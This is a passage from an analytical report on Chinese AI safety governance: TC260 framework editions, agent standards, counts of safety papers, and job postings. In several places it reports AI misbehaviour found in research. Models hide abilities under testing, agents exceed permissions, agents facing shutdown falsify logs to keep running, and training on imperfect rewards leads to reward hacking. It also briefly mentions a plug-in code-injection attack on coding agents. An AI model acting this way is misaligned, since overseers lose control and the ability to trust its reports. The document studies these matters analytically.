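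The explanatory note to the national draft and any table of comments are the best places to find out why the passage was removed. If the drafters removed it because it could not be tested, we would expect them to have removed other general exhortations at the same time. If companies pushed for the removal, we would expect them to have asked for it, or the drafters to have relaxed costly requirements elsewhere. Loss of interest seems unlikely, because TC260 has since returned to severe risks in every edition of its framework. The framework is weaker evidence against company pressure, because it is voluntary and companies have little reason to oppose a mention of severe risks in it.

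The drafters most plausibly deleted the passage because the risks were hard to test for, because the topic had moved to the framework, or both. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that officials cared less about biological weapons. It is better evidence about companies' obligations, because the CAC applies these requirements when developers file their models, and the May draft gave developers no instruction about long-term risks.

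### Three editions of the framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024, 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, each time during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Version 1.0 (2024) states that it aims to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others.

Secondary accounts disagree even about how the first edition was organised. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes two categories in 1.0, risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application. According to SESEC, 2.0 added a third for derivative risks, which arise as AI spreads through society. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), agrees. Geopolitechs puts all three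 categories in 1.0, perhaps because it sorted the contents of 1.0 under the headings of 2.0. Even if the third category was new in 2.0, the concerns under it were not necessarily new. The first edition already covered loss of control, so someone who relied only on the categories could wrongly date that concern to 2025.

TC260's treatment of loss of control has become more practical. Geopolitechs summarises loss of control in 1.0 as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control. By 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In 3.0, TC260 still lists AI escaping human control among the derivative risks. But it also lists related behaviour alongside hallucination in its section on model defects, such as exceeding rules to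 finish a task, taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or refusing a user's instructions.

The same section contains the reports of models that hid their abilities once they recognised a test. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, a significant acknowledgement from a committee that writes tests. Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs report nothing similar in the first two editions. TC260 had thus returned to deception by AI, in more detail, almost three years after the October 2023 draft.

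These reports concern "individual models" (个别模型) that TC260 doesn't name. They show that the drafters follow international findings on deception, but not that anyone has looked for deception in a Chinese model.

Version 3.0 covers cyber risk more fully than the published summaries of the earlier editions do. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists cybersecurity among the subjects of 1.0, and Sheehan and Singer found a warning in 2.0 that open models would help criminals train malicious ones. In 3.0, TC260 identifies three problems: AI enables people without technical skill to carry out attacks, defences based on fixed rules fall behind, and agents may begin attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The committee adds that severe cases could cause large cyber incidents without warning. It also discusses the weaknesses of both open and closed models: people can remove the safeguards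 from open models, whose developers cannot repair every copy, while outsiders find it hard to audit closed ones.

The clearest change on biological weapons came in 2.0. It warns about loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, including the risk that terrorists could obtain it through AI systems that retrieve documents. It proposes that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor who wrote a Chinese explainer of 2.0, considered the new discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes. In the opening principles of 3.0, TC260 calls for shared norms on AI's catastrophic risks and timely measures against dangers to human survival. OhmyNews describes 3.0 as including all the disaster risks in the American debate. Both statements are too general to show whether TC260 strengthened or weakened its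 wording on biological weapons.

Risk grading was only a concept in Version 1.0. Version 2.0 introduced five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. TC260 keeps these three factors in Version 3.0. For severe risks, the grade can depend heavily on how an assessor combines them. In an invented example, a model scores 5 for intelligence because it could help design a pathogen, but 1 for use and 1 for scale because only one laboratory runs it. Averaging the scores gives 2.3, while taking the highest gives 5. A standard that averaged the factors could therefore give a small but very dangerous deployment a low grade.

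Agents became a separate risk category in 3.0, divided into problems with permissions, planning, tools and memory. Wen explained on CCTV that agents' online actions can now affect the physical world. In Chinese, the appendix on agents is nine pages long, compared with three for the appendix on grading. According to OhmyNews, the agent appendix tells organisations to give each agent an identity and minimal permissions, require human approval for high-risk actions, and revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. The article aptly compares this to personnel management. Most of these controls would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent even if nobody knew why it had misbehaved.

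#### The English and the Chinese

The CAC's bilingual text of 3.0 has 48 pages of Chinese followed by a longer English version. The headings in the two tables of contents correspond, but the translation is loose in places. The Chinese word for derivative (衍生) is translated as "secondary" in the heading on risks and "derivative" in the heading on countermeasures, so an English search for either word misses one of the headings. The day after publication, the foreign ministry's spokesman referred to "inherent and secondary risks", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He was very probably using the same Chinese term.

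A more important difference is in the heading of the first principle, which in Chinese gives two separate aims, being inclusive and prudent, and ensuring safety. The English is "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", which makes tolerance of innovation a means to safety. TC260 keeps the two aims separate in the Chinese paragraph too, first asking regulators to leave room for trial and error and then insisting on a safety bottom line.

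The translators also used "safety" for *anquan* in headings where "security" would sometimes fit better. In the Chinese text, the chapter called "Inherent safety risks of AI" includes the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software. OhmyNews considered this the most notable clause in the document. A longer list of risks therefore doesn't necessarily mean more concern about catastrophe.

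The foreign ministry's use of 3.0 also complicates Sheehan and Singer's argument about 2.0, that the framework mainly addresses a domestic audience. PTI reported that the spokesman cited the new edition when journalists asked about warnings from American researchers. According to OhmyNews, the edition's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to choose sides. These two principles give developers little guidance on how to build a model. The framework still informs domestic standards, but part of 3.0 also seems to have been useful to diplomats.

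### The working group and its agent standards

TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Previously, a single group covered AI safety, quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a national centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

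TC260's six priorities for 2026 are less ambitious than Zhou's remarks. The priorities are grading of AI applications, assessment of companies' security capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and data security together with personal information. Agents and guardrails are the most relevant to loss of control. The list does not mention biological misuse or deception of evaluators.

The group also has a mandate to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260's current plan, from January 2025, lists the standards it wanted for implementing the first framework. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China noted that the committee had not yet updated the plan for version 2.0 of the framework. A new plan would show which risks in version 3.0 the committee intends to write standards for, so it would be more informative than another edition of the framework.

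TC260 has gone furthest on agents. Its 90-page report, which AI Safety in China summarised, sorts 11 threats by an agent's ability to perceive, plan, remember and act. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI read as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. But these controls, like those in the May agent policy, would also help against everyday mistakes.

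The report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The first on the list is a general security framework for agents. Others cover security testing, connections between agents, and the grading of agent applications.

This general framework is easy to confuse with the mandatory agent standard. AI Safety in China had mentioned a national standard on agent security frameworks in its previous issue. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

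Work on it had only just begun by mid-September. The next informative document would be a draft for comment, and China normally also notifies the World Trade Organization of mandatory standards that may affect trade. Analysts should check whether the project keeps its Q number. Approving it as a recommended standard instead would soften it considerably, even if every technical clause stayed the same.

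### From standards to conduct

A voluntary document can still influence companies. Wen told CCTV that regulators can use 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that companies that follow it may gain consumers' trust. Lawyers advising businesses already use the framework. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a guide to the May 2026 agent policy, combines language from 2.0 and the OECD to define an agent. This shows that the framework affects how companies understand their obligations, but not that it has led them to change a model.

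The framework has also led to formal standards, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading, but the committee still listed grading as a priority more than six months later. An early call for drafters is a good sign that a standard is coming, but it doesn't reliably indicate when.

Severe risks are much less certain to follow the same route. Suppose 9 of 30 risks in a framework lead to testable standards within two years, and all nine concern content or data. The overall rate is 30%, but that would be the wrong estimate for biological weapons. The record for severe risks might be zero out of four, and with so few cases their true rate could still be as high as about 53% (at 95% confidence). These figures are invented, but TC260's list is also short, with nearly 30 risks in version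 2.0.

There is even less evidence that standards change developers' conduct. AI Safety in China reported that in CAICT's first results for 2026, agents running on users' devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Standards may explain this difference, since Chinese standards have covered harmful content for longer and in more detail than agents' actions. The difference could also arise because filtering text is easier than controlling an agent. CAICT anonymises its results, so readers cannot compare companies that helped write the standards with those that did not.

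A better test would compare changes over time in a risk that a standard covers and one that it doesn't:

estimated effect = (change in the covered risk) − (change in the uncovered risk)

For example, suppose the rate of forbidden political answers falls from 20% in models released before a standard to 5% in models released after it, while the rate of dangerous biology answers falls from 30% to 25%. The standard's estimated effect is the difference between these declines, a reduction of 10 percentage points. Open weights make this comparison practical because an evaluator can still download the older models and give them the same questions as the new ones.

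The estimate assumes that both rates would have fallen equally without the standard, which is doubtful if developers had other reasons to work on political content first. The CAC's filing process is one such reason, and the comparison would not separate its effect from the effect of the standard's text. Testing foreign models from the same period could show how much of the change was global. The evaluator should also include models from before the first public draft, since companies in the drafting group may have adopted the requirements early or written their existing practices into the standard.

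## Counting Chinese safety papers

Standards show what regulators ask of developers, but research papers are closer to the work itself because they usually describe an experiment. Papers are also plentiful and mostly in English, which makes them easy to count, though the total may be a poor measure of concern. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited a growing number of research papers, along with public statements and government documents, as evidence that China shared Western worries about extreme risks.

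Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many there are, who writes them and who cites them. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), research institutions, governments and funding bodies use it to measure output, impact and collaboration. It is much less useful for finding out how a company handles its most capable models, a purpose it wasn't designed for.

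### From a database to a number

An analyst first chooses which collection of papers to search. ETO, the group behind the Scout feed, uses a merged collection that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put at 260 million scholarly articles. A collection this large allows comparisons between countries, but nobody can read all of it, so software has to pick out the relevant papers.

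The analyst also has to decide what "AI safety" means. A narrow definition might include only work on severe risks, while a broad one also covers bias, privacy and protection against hackers. Semafor reported that ETO's researchers chose a broad definition. A Chinese-language search for 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) returns work on security as well as safety.

Keywords are the simplest way to retrieve papers, and anyone can check them. But "alignment" also describes matching images to captions, and a paper about stopping a model from helping with nerve agents may never use the word "safety". One alternative is a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled. Some researchers start from a list of organisations instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added work from 35 labs and some individual authors to its collection of safety papers, and its sources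 include Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A count of Chinese papers in a collection like this would depend partly on how many Chinese labs the compilers thought to include.

The analyst next removes duplicates, since the same work may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, sometimes under different titles. The analyst then assigns each paper to countries and institutions, normally by the authors' employers rather than their citizenship, so a Chinese scientist at Stanford counts as American.

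The last decision is how to count papers with authors in more than one country. Suppose a paper has three authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at Stanford. Full counting gives one paper to China and one to the United States, so national totals add up to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting splits the paper, either equally among authors (0.75 to China and 0.25 to the United States) or equally between countries (0.5 each). Some analysts give the whole paper to the first author's country.

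These choices can change the ranking. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted papers on AI bias, which broad definitions of safety include. It found 389 with American authors, 60 with Chinese authors and 13 with both. Splitting the 13 joint papers equally would cut China's total by 11% and the American total by less than 2%. The paper ranks China second by number of authors, with 241 to Britain's 183. Britain had more papers, 79 to 60, but China had slightly more papers as the first author's country, 51 to 47.

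### Why small fields are hard to count

Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search returns, and precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant. A classifier with few errors can still have poor precision if the field is small. As an illustration, take 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 concern safety. The classifier finds 80% of the safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

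correct hits = 0.80 × 2,000 = 1,600

false hits = 0.01 × 98,000 = 980

precision = 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 980) = 62%

More than a third of the results are not safety papers, because other papers outnumber safety papers 49 to 1. If the analyst wanted only papers on severe risks and there were 200 of them, the same error rates would produce 160 correct results and 998 false ones, a precision of 14%.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

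true number = (hits − false-positive rate × all papers) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2,580 − 1,000) ÷ 0.79, or 2,000. Measuring the error rates is laborious, though, because somebody has to read a sample of the papers the classifier rejected, and only about 4 in every 1,000 of those would be missed safety papers.

The errors also distort comparisons between countries, because false hits increase with a country's total output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China publishes 40,000 AI papers, 400 of them on safety, and the United States publishes 20,000, with 800 on safety. The same classifier would return 716 papers for China and 832 for the United States. China would seem to have 86% as many safety papers as the United States when it really had half as many. China does publish more AI papers than any other country, so this error probably overstates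 its safety output relative to other countries'. The classifier could also err in the other direction if it was trained mainly on Western papers and misses Chinese ones that use different vocabulary.

### ETO's figures by country

ETO's *AI safety*, a page of its Research Almanac, gives the broadest comparison. It counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation (12%). Germany comes third with 2,588. China's output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%.

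The previous edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles worldwide, around 2% of all AI research. This is the same proportion as in the worked example, and ETO warns that its classifier sometimes produces false positives. Chinese organisations again accounted for 12% of the articles and were less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole.

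Comparing the two editions would be a mistake, because ETO very probably changed its underlying data, its classifier or its information about authors' employers. The American share is 30% in the earlier edition and 21% in the later one, although five of the six years are the same. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 articles, well above the later figure of 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American total, since American output was growing. The American share of the most-cited articles has fallen in a similar way, from 58% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% and then 30%. Read as a trend, these percentages would suggest a collapse in American safety research that the article counts don't support.

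### Concordia AI's series

Concordia AI counts papers in a much smaller field. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected preprints and papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It included only research on large models or AI models for science, which excluded many safety papers about smaller models. It also excluded research on security topics such as protecting model weights from theft, but included research on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and on models' resistance to adversarial attack.

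That edition, published in May, found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. Concordia AI's review of 2024 counted about 7 a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024. By November 2025 the database held over 700 papers going back to April 2023, according to AI Safety in China.

The last figure works out at about 22 papers a month, but the rate rose over the period. The earlier rates imply roughly 280 papers by the end of 2024, which leaves about 420 for the first eleven months of 2025, or 38 a month. Concordia AI had suggested at the end of 2024 that interest might be levelling off. It seems not to have levelled off, unless Concordia AI loosened its criteria or later added older papers it had missed. The 2026 edition of the report, which Concordia AI released in July with an interactive website, is the natural place to check this estimate.

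| | ETO | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2024 | April 2023–November 2025 |
| Chinese papers | 6,772 | Over 700 |
| Subject | Safety, security and related concerns | Safety of large models and AI for science |
| Selection | Trained classifier | Concordia AI's own selection |
| What makes a paper Chinese | One author at a Chinese organisation | A substantial Chinese contribution |
| Other countries | Yes | No |

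Dividing 700 by 6,772 wouldn't give the share of Chinese safety research that concerns frontier models, because the periods differ and some papers in Concordia AI's database may be missing from ETO's. Concordia AI's series is better for following frontier research over time, but only ETO's can be used to compare China's output with that of other countries.

The rise in papers in Concordia AI's database is real, but some of it probably reflects the popularity of large language models. Between 2023 and 2025 many AI researchers moved from small models to large ones. A laboratory that had studied adversarial attacks for years would have entered the database when it made that switch, without becoming any more worried about AI.

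The count of research groups has a different problem. Concordia AI calls a group "key" if at least one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors, who have usually guided the work, on three or more papers. It found 11 such groups in May 2024 and 24 in December. If it counted papers from the whole database both times, some groups would have passed the threshold simply because they had seven more months to publish. A group that published a paper every six months would have had two by May and three by December.

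### Universities, state laboratories and developers

Most of the key groups are in universities. Concordia AI counted two private company laboratories among them in May 2024 and five by the end of the year. The first two were very probably ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China. Concordia AI noted that ByteDance's researchers had done the relevant work in the United States. So in early 2024 it had apparently found no private Chinese developer with a key safety group in China.

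ETO's company table is the best available evidence on the share of safety papers that comes from developers. It lists 162 safety articles with authors from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 76 from Baidu. Together they account for at most about 5% of China's total, while Tsinghua alone has 588 articles. The three most prolific American companies account for up to 8% of the American total, so universities dominate in both countries, though somewhat more in China. Tencent and Alibaba have similar counts to Amazon (194) and Meta (124).

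DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and ByteDance aren't among ETO's top ten companies, so each had at most 76 articles if ETO matched their names correctly. Several of these companies were founded during the period, and small teams racing to build models have less time to write papers than university researchers do.

Full counting also exaggerates companies' contributions when they supply one author out of ten. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) avoids this by adjusting each institution's credit by its share of a paper's authors. By this method, it counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. The same calculation for Tencent would show whether its 162 articles were mostly its own work or that of university partners.

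Recent Chinese papers suggest that partners often matter. The spring 2026 brief from AI Safety in China listed 12 technical papers and gave affiliations for 11. Three of those 11 included a company (China Mobile, Tencent or ByteDance), each time alongside a university or a state-backed laboratory. Concordia AI chose these papers from many others, so they give only an indication of how common such partnerships are.

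Shanghai AI Laboratory appeared on four papers. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026), and has a dedicated safety programme. It also trains the InternLM models, so it fits both columns of a table that separates state laboratories from developers, and listing it in only one would be arbitrary. Its papers are good evidence about a state-backed institute that builds models, but they don't show what DeepSeek or Moonshot does.

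Developers probably do more relevant research than any of these counts show, because some of it doesn't look like safety research. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper with "No silver bullet" in its title, about how to reward coding agents reliably. Colville reports that it concluded that training a model hard on an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. This finding matters a great deal for loss of control, but a keyword search for "safety" could easily miss the paper.

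### What topics, citations and funding add

A paper's topic is usually a better indication of its relevance to severe risks than its presence in a database. Alignment and robustness were the largest categories in Concordia AI's review of 2024, while work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was small but growing. Seventeen papers that year had "agent" in the title, about 8% of the total.

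These categories are too broad to show how much research addresses severe risks. Evaluation, for example, includes two benchmarks from Shanghai AI Laboratory. FLAMES tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony, while SALAD-Bench has questions on biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on critical infrastructure. Only SALAD-Bench deals much with severe risks. Concordia AI's 2024 review described three papers on the dangers of AI in science, out of more than 200 papers that year. There may have been others, but the number on chemical or biological misuse was clearly much smaller than the total.

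Research on loss of control has become more direct since then. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models they tested misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, and better reasoning changed how agents misbehaved without reducing the misbehavior. A Fudan University team built test environments in which files and software tools run as real code while a language model writes the dialogue. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. A few experiments like these are better evidence of serious scientific interest in loss of control than several hundred papers on making chatbots refuse offensive requests.

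Citations show whether other researchers use the work. American safety articles in ETO's data averaged 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5, but the Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. ETO's list of top-cited articles largely avoids this problem by taking the most-cited 10% from each year. About 13.5% of the Chinese articles are on that list, nearly the same as the American share of 13.9%. Tsinghua has 145 articles on it, more than any other organisation. These figures give little support to the idea that Chinese safety papers are numerous but mediocre. However, they don't show whether companies use the work, since researchers may cite a benchmark hundreds of times even if no company has run it on a product.

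ChinaTalk argues that material constraints, rather than ideology, are the main obstacle to AI safety work in China. Independent safety organisations have almost no money, and researchers have no obvious career path beyond an underfunded doctorate or one of a few jobs. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and foreign non-profits have to register or work through an approved Chinese partner. A low number of papers may therefore reflect a shortage of paid positions rather than a lack of interest.

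Funding also influences which questions researchers ask. A researcher at a state-backed laboratory is less free than one at a small American non-profit to spend years on a topic that officials consider fanciful. Authors normally name their grants at the end of a paper, so an analyst can check who funded the work. A grant for work on deceptive models would be evidence of the funder's priorities, whether the funder is the state or a developer.

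### What the counts leave out

ETO omits articles published solely in Chinese. Its *The state of global AI research*, which covers all of AI, acknowledges that including them would probably raise Chinese organisations' totals further. The effect on counts of technical safety research is likely to be modest because the leading machine-learning conferences publish in English. It is probably larger for law, public policy and military research, where scholars write for a domestic audience. An English-only count misses work like the doctoral student's article that compared AI risk to Chernobyl. Analysts can search Chinese databases directly, though foreigners' access has become restricted.

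Publication incentives can raise the number of safety papers even when concern about safety hasn't changed. Academics need papers for jobs and promotion, and attacks on models take few resources to study. A student can download an open model, try a new attack and report how often it works. In one paper from the spring 2026 brief, an attack that hid malicious code in the plug-ins used by coding agents succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a cruder method. Such results are useful, but a steady supply of these papers can come from career pressure as easily as from worry about catastrophe.

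A paper about a successful safeguard helps a company's recruitment and reputation, while one showing that its flagship model gives good advice on pathogens could cause trouble with customers and regulators. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. Companies' published papers therefore probably overrepresent successes and tests of other developers' models.

### From a paper to a production model

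A safety paper shows that its authors can do a certain kind of research and were interested enough to finish it, but not that their employer uses the method in a model it sells. In March 2026, for instance, Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance and others published SafeSci, a way of evaluating the safety of language models in scientific fields. ByteDance's name on the paper doesn't show that its product teams ran the tests before a release, or even knew about them. Company researchers often work with university students on projects unrelated to the company's next model.

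Suppose the earlier claim, that a developer tests before each release whether its flagship models can help with biological weapons, again starts with a 25% chance of being true. Suppose also that 40% of developers that run such tests would co-author a paper like SafeSci, compared with 20% of those that don't. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability to 40%. Ten more papers from the same team would add much less than the first, because a productive research group would write them whether or not anyone applied the results.

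A safety paper alone is evidence about the developer's research department, but other details can strengthen its link to practice. The developer's main model report might credit the same researchers or give the model's score on the paper's benchmark. An outside evaluator might find that a model released after the paper resists the attack described in it, while the previous model did not.

Chinese safety research sometimes leads to practical fixes. AI Safety in China reported that researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in the agent program OpenClaw and supplied a patch. This is much closer to practice than a new benchmark, but the researchers' institutions hadn't built the software, and publishing a patch doesn't show how many users installed it.

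Developers have been far slower to publish safety results for their own models. While Chinese scientists were producing dozens of frontier-safety papers a month, the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for just 3.6% of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). China evidently has people who can run such tests, so a national shortage of expertise doesn't explain the gap well. The companies may not have hired enough of these people, may test but keep the results private, or may not test.

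## Reading job postings

A company needs people to run safety tests before it can publish results, so recruitment pages are a natural place to look next. A developer can keep its budget and training methods secret, but it has to tell outsiders what skills it needs in order to hire them. The paragraph about the employer's mission is marketing, but the listed duties and minimum qualifications are usually accurate because misdescribing the work would attract the wrong applicants.

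Employers can still limit what they reveal by choosing a vague title or recruiting through an agency. The recruitment firm Randstad, for example, advertised for an engineer in AI *anquan* (safety or security) and identified the employer only as its client.

### From a recruitment page to a count

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) is the fullest recent study. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, and covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba as of 23 June 2026.

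Companies' own sites usually give better information than job boards. The job site ResumeGeni's copy of a March 2026 DeepSeek posting shows the department, two cities and a publication date, but the salary field is blank. ScoutJobs' *Research Scientist*, a copy of a ByteDance safety advertisement, is dated only "Posted 9 hours ago", so anyone who saves the page also has to record the day. Companies take advertisements down, so a regular archive is valuable. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Epoch's Chinese study covers a single day.

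The analyst then removes duplicates. *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022), a CSET report, began with 10.1 million postings from four Chinese job boards and discarded 3.3 million as duplicates. Among a single developer's postings, the more common problem is one vacancy listed in several cities. When Wu and colleagues mapped postings, they divided each of these equally among its cities. An analyst can also remove too many postings, since two identical advertisements may be for two real vacancies.

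Next, an analyst has to code each posting, which means sorting it into categories by the duties it describes. Job titles are a poor guide to those duties. The DeepSeek posting of March 2026 is for a "test development engineer" who tests apps and websites, and a search for "testing" would return it alongside jobs in model evaluation. The analyst also needs a rule for postings that leave information out. Chinese developers in Epoch's data required an average of 1.6 years' experience if postings without a stated requirement counted as zero, but 3.4 years if only explicit figures counted. The American average was 5.5 years either way.

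Comparisons between companies can mislead because companies divide their work differently. Wu and colleagues compared commercial strategies only among Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, since ByteDance's Seed and Alibaba's Qwen are research teams whose parent companies may handle sales. Comparisons of safety hiring have the same problem. If a company's compliance department does the safety work, as has been common in China, the advertisements may not appear among the AI laboratory's openings.

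American figures are an awkward benchmark for Chinese safety hiring. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but those totals combine safety, policy and security jobs. A Chinese count limited to alignment would be lower even if the companies were hiring for identical jobs.

An analyst tracking job postings over time should look at both the number of safety openings and their share of all openings. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 openings in March, and Wu and colleagues found 47 in June. If, hypothetically, one opening on each date had been for safety, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to 2% even though the number of safety openings had not changed.

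### What six developers' openings revealed

The postings were most informative about hardware. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, software for Nvidia chips. This is strong evidence that it runs models on Nvidia hardware, because it would have little other reason to require those skills. In a separate Seed posting, ByteDance gave priority to applicants who knew the Chinese chip lines Ascend and Cambricon, which shows interest in alternatives to Nvidia but not how far it had adopted them. Z.ai wrote in one posting that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. But the model has only 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues thought it was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Z.ai's largest. They guessed that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

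Start-ups also seemed to be building their own data centres. MiniMax wanted staff to help build one, Moonshot was recruiting people to combine rented cloud capacity with its own centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) located two of DeepSeek's roles in Ulanqab, a city in that region. Its analysis and Epoch's both draw on the same recruitment drive, so their agreement about Inner Mongolia isn't independent confirmation.

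Z.ai's sales and marketing openings were mostly for selling to businesses, while those at MiniMax and Moonshot were mostly in marketing. Wu and colleagues could check this against revenue. Consumer products brought in about 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025, while 73.7% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. This match is some reason to trust job postings as evidence of commercial strategy. Nobody has made a similar check for safety, partly because there is no public figure to compare the postings with.

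The advertisements didn't show how much computing power any developer had. They also didn't mention foreign cloud services, which a Chinese company could use to get around American controls on chip exports. A requirement for Nvidia skills doesn't show whether a company uses these services, since the chips could be in China or abroad.

Epoch's published table divides the companies' work into eight areas: coding, companionship, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and wearable or other hardware. It has no row for safety, but that reflects the questions Wu and colleagues were asking and doesn't mean that the 1,604 postings included no safety jobs. ByteDance had advertised a $60-an-hour doctoral internship in AI safety less than a month before the snapshot, according to Internexxus' *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026).

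### What a sample of millions adds

After removing duplicates, Gehlhaus and colleagues had 6.8 million postings from the spring of 2021. The data predates ChatGPT and ByteDance's Seed team, but it shows what can be learned from a large sample. They trained a program to sort the postings by occupation and classified 31% as part of the AI workforce. Their definition was broad and included anyone who could work on an AI product with a little training, as well as sales and purchasing staff. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) kept only postings for technical jobs that mentioned an AI keyword, which left 58,229, or 0.9% of the total.

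A sample of that size describes the general labour market well. Peterson and colleagues found that three metropolitan regions accounted for 78% of the technical AI postings, and that 2,877 postings mentioned surveillance techniques or programmes such as facial recognition. The dataset was nearly useless for studying military hiring. It contained 79 AI openings at nine defence-affiliated universities and only two from the People's Liberation Army. The army almost certainly wanted more AI specialists than that, and Peterson and colleagues thought it probably recruited through other channels.

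Safety researchers are probably closer to the military case. Collecting more postings reduces random error but doesn't capture jobs that employers never put on a public board. A few dozen openings on the right developer's own site can therefore be more useful than millions from general job boards.

### Separating the jobs called *anquan*

Four kinds of work can appear under the same Chinese word.

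| Kind of work | Duties to look for | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Detecting or filtering forbidden and offensive material | Little |
| Information security | Protecting systems, data and models from attackers | Indirect |
| Cyber capability | Training models to find or exploit software flaws | May increase them |
| Alignment and dangerous-capability testing | Keeping agents within their authority; testing for help with weapons or attacks | Direct |

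RealAI (2025), a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, describes AI *anquan* as one of its two specialities. Its campus recruitment advertisement sought a computer-vision engineer whose duties included data security, detecting AI-generated media and content moderation. Zoom's *Information Security (SC)* describes an "AI 安全工程师" who would protect the American company's infrastructure. The Randstad job combined defences for language models with scanning for vulnerabilities. A keyword search could return all of these advertisements as "AI safety", although none mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

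Jobs that build cyber capability are the easiest to misread. According to The Strategist, DeepSeek wanted engineers for a "Cybersecurity Special Project" who could write exploit code and design tasks to measure a model's performance. The engineers would also train agents to spot vulnerabilities, and the posting doesn't state the project's purpose, so the tasks aren't clear evidence of dangerous-capability testing. MiniMax sought a researcher to strengthen its models' cybersecurity capabilities, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board filed the vacancy under "AI safety & policy" in its listing, *AI Security Researcher*. An analyst who counted either job as safety hiring might mistake an increase in risk for a precaution. It helps to look for a link between the tests and a decision, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release.

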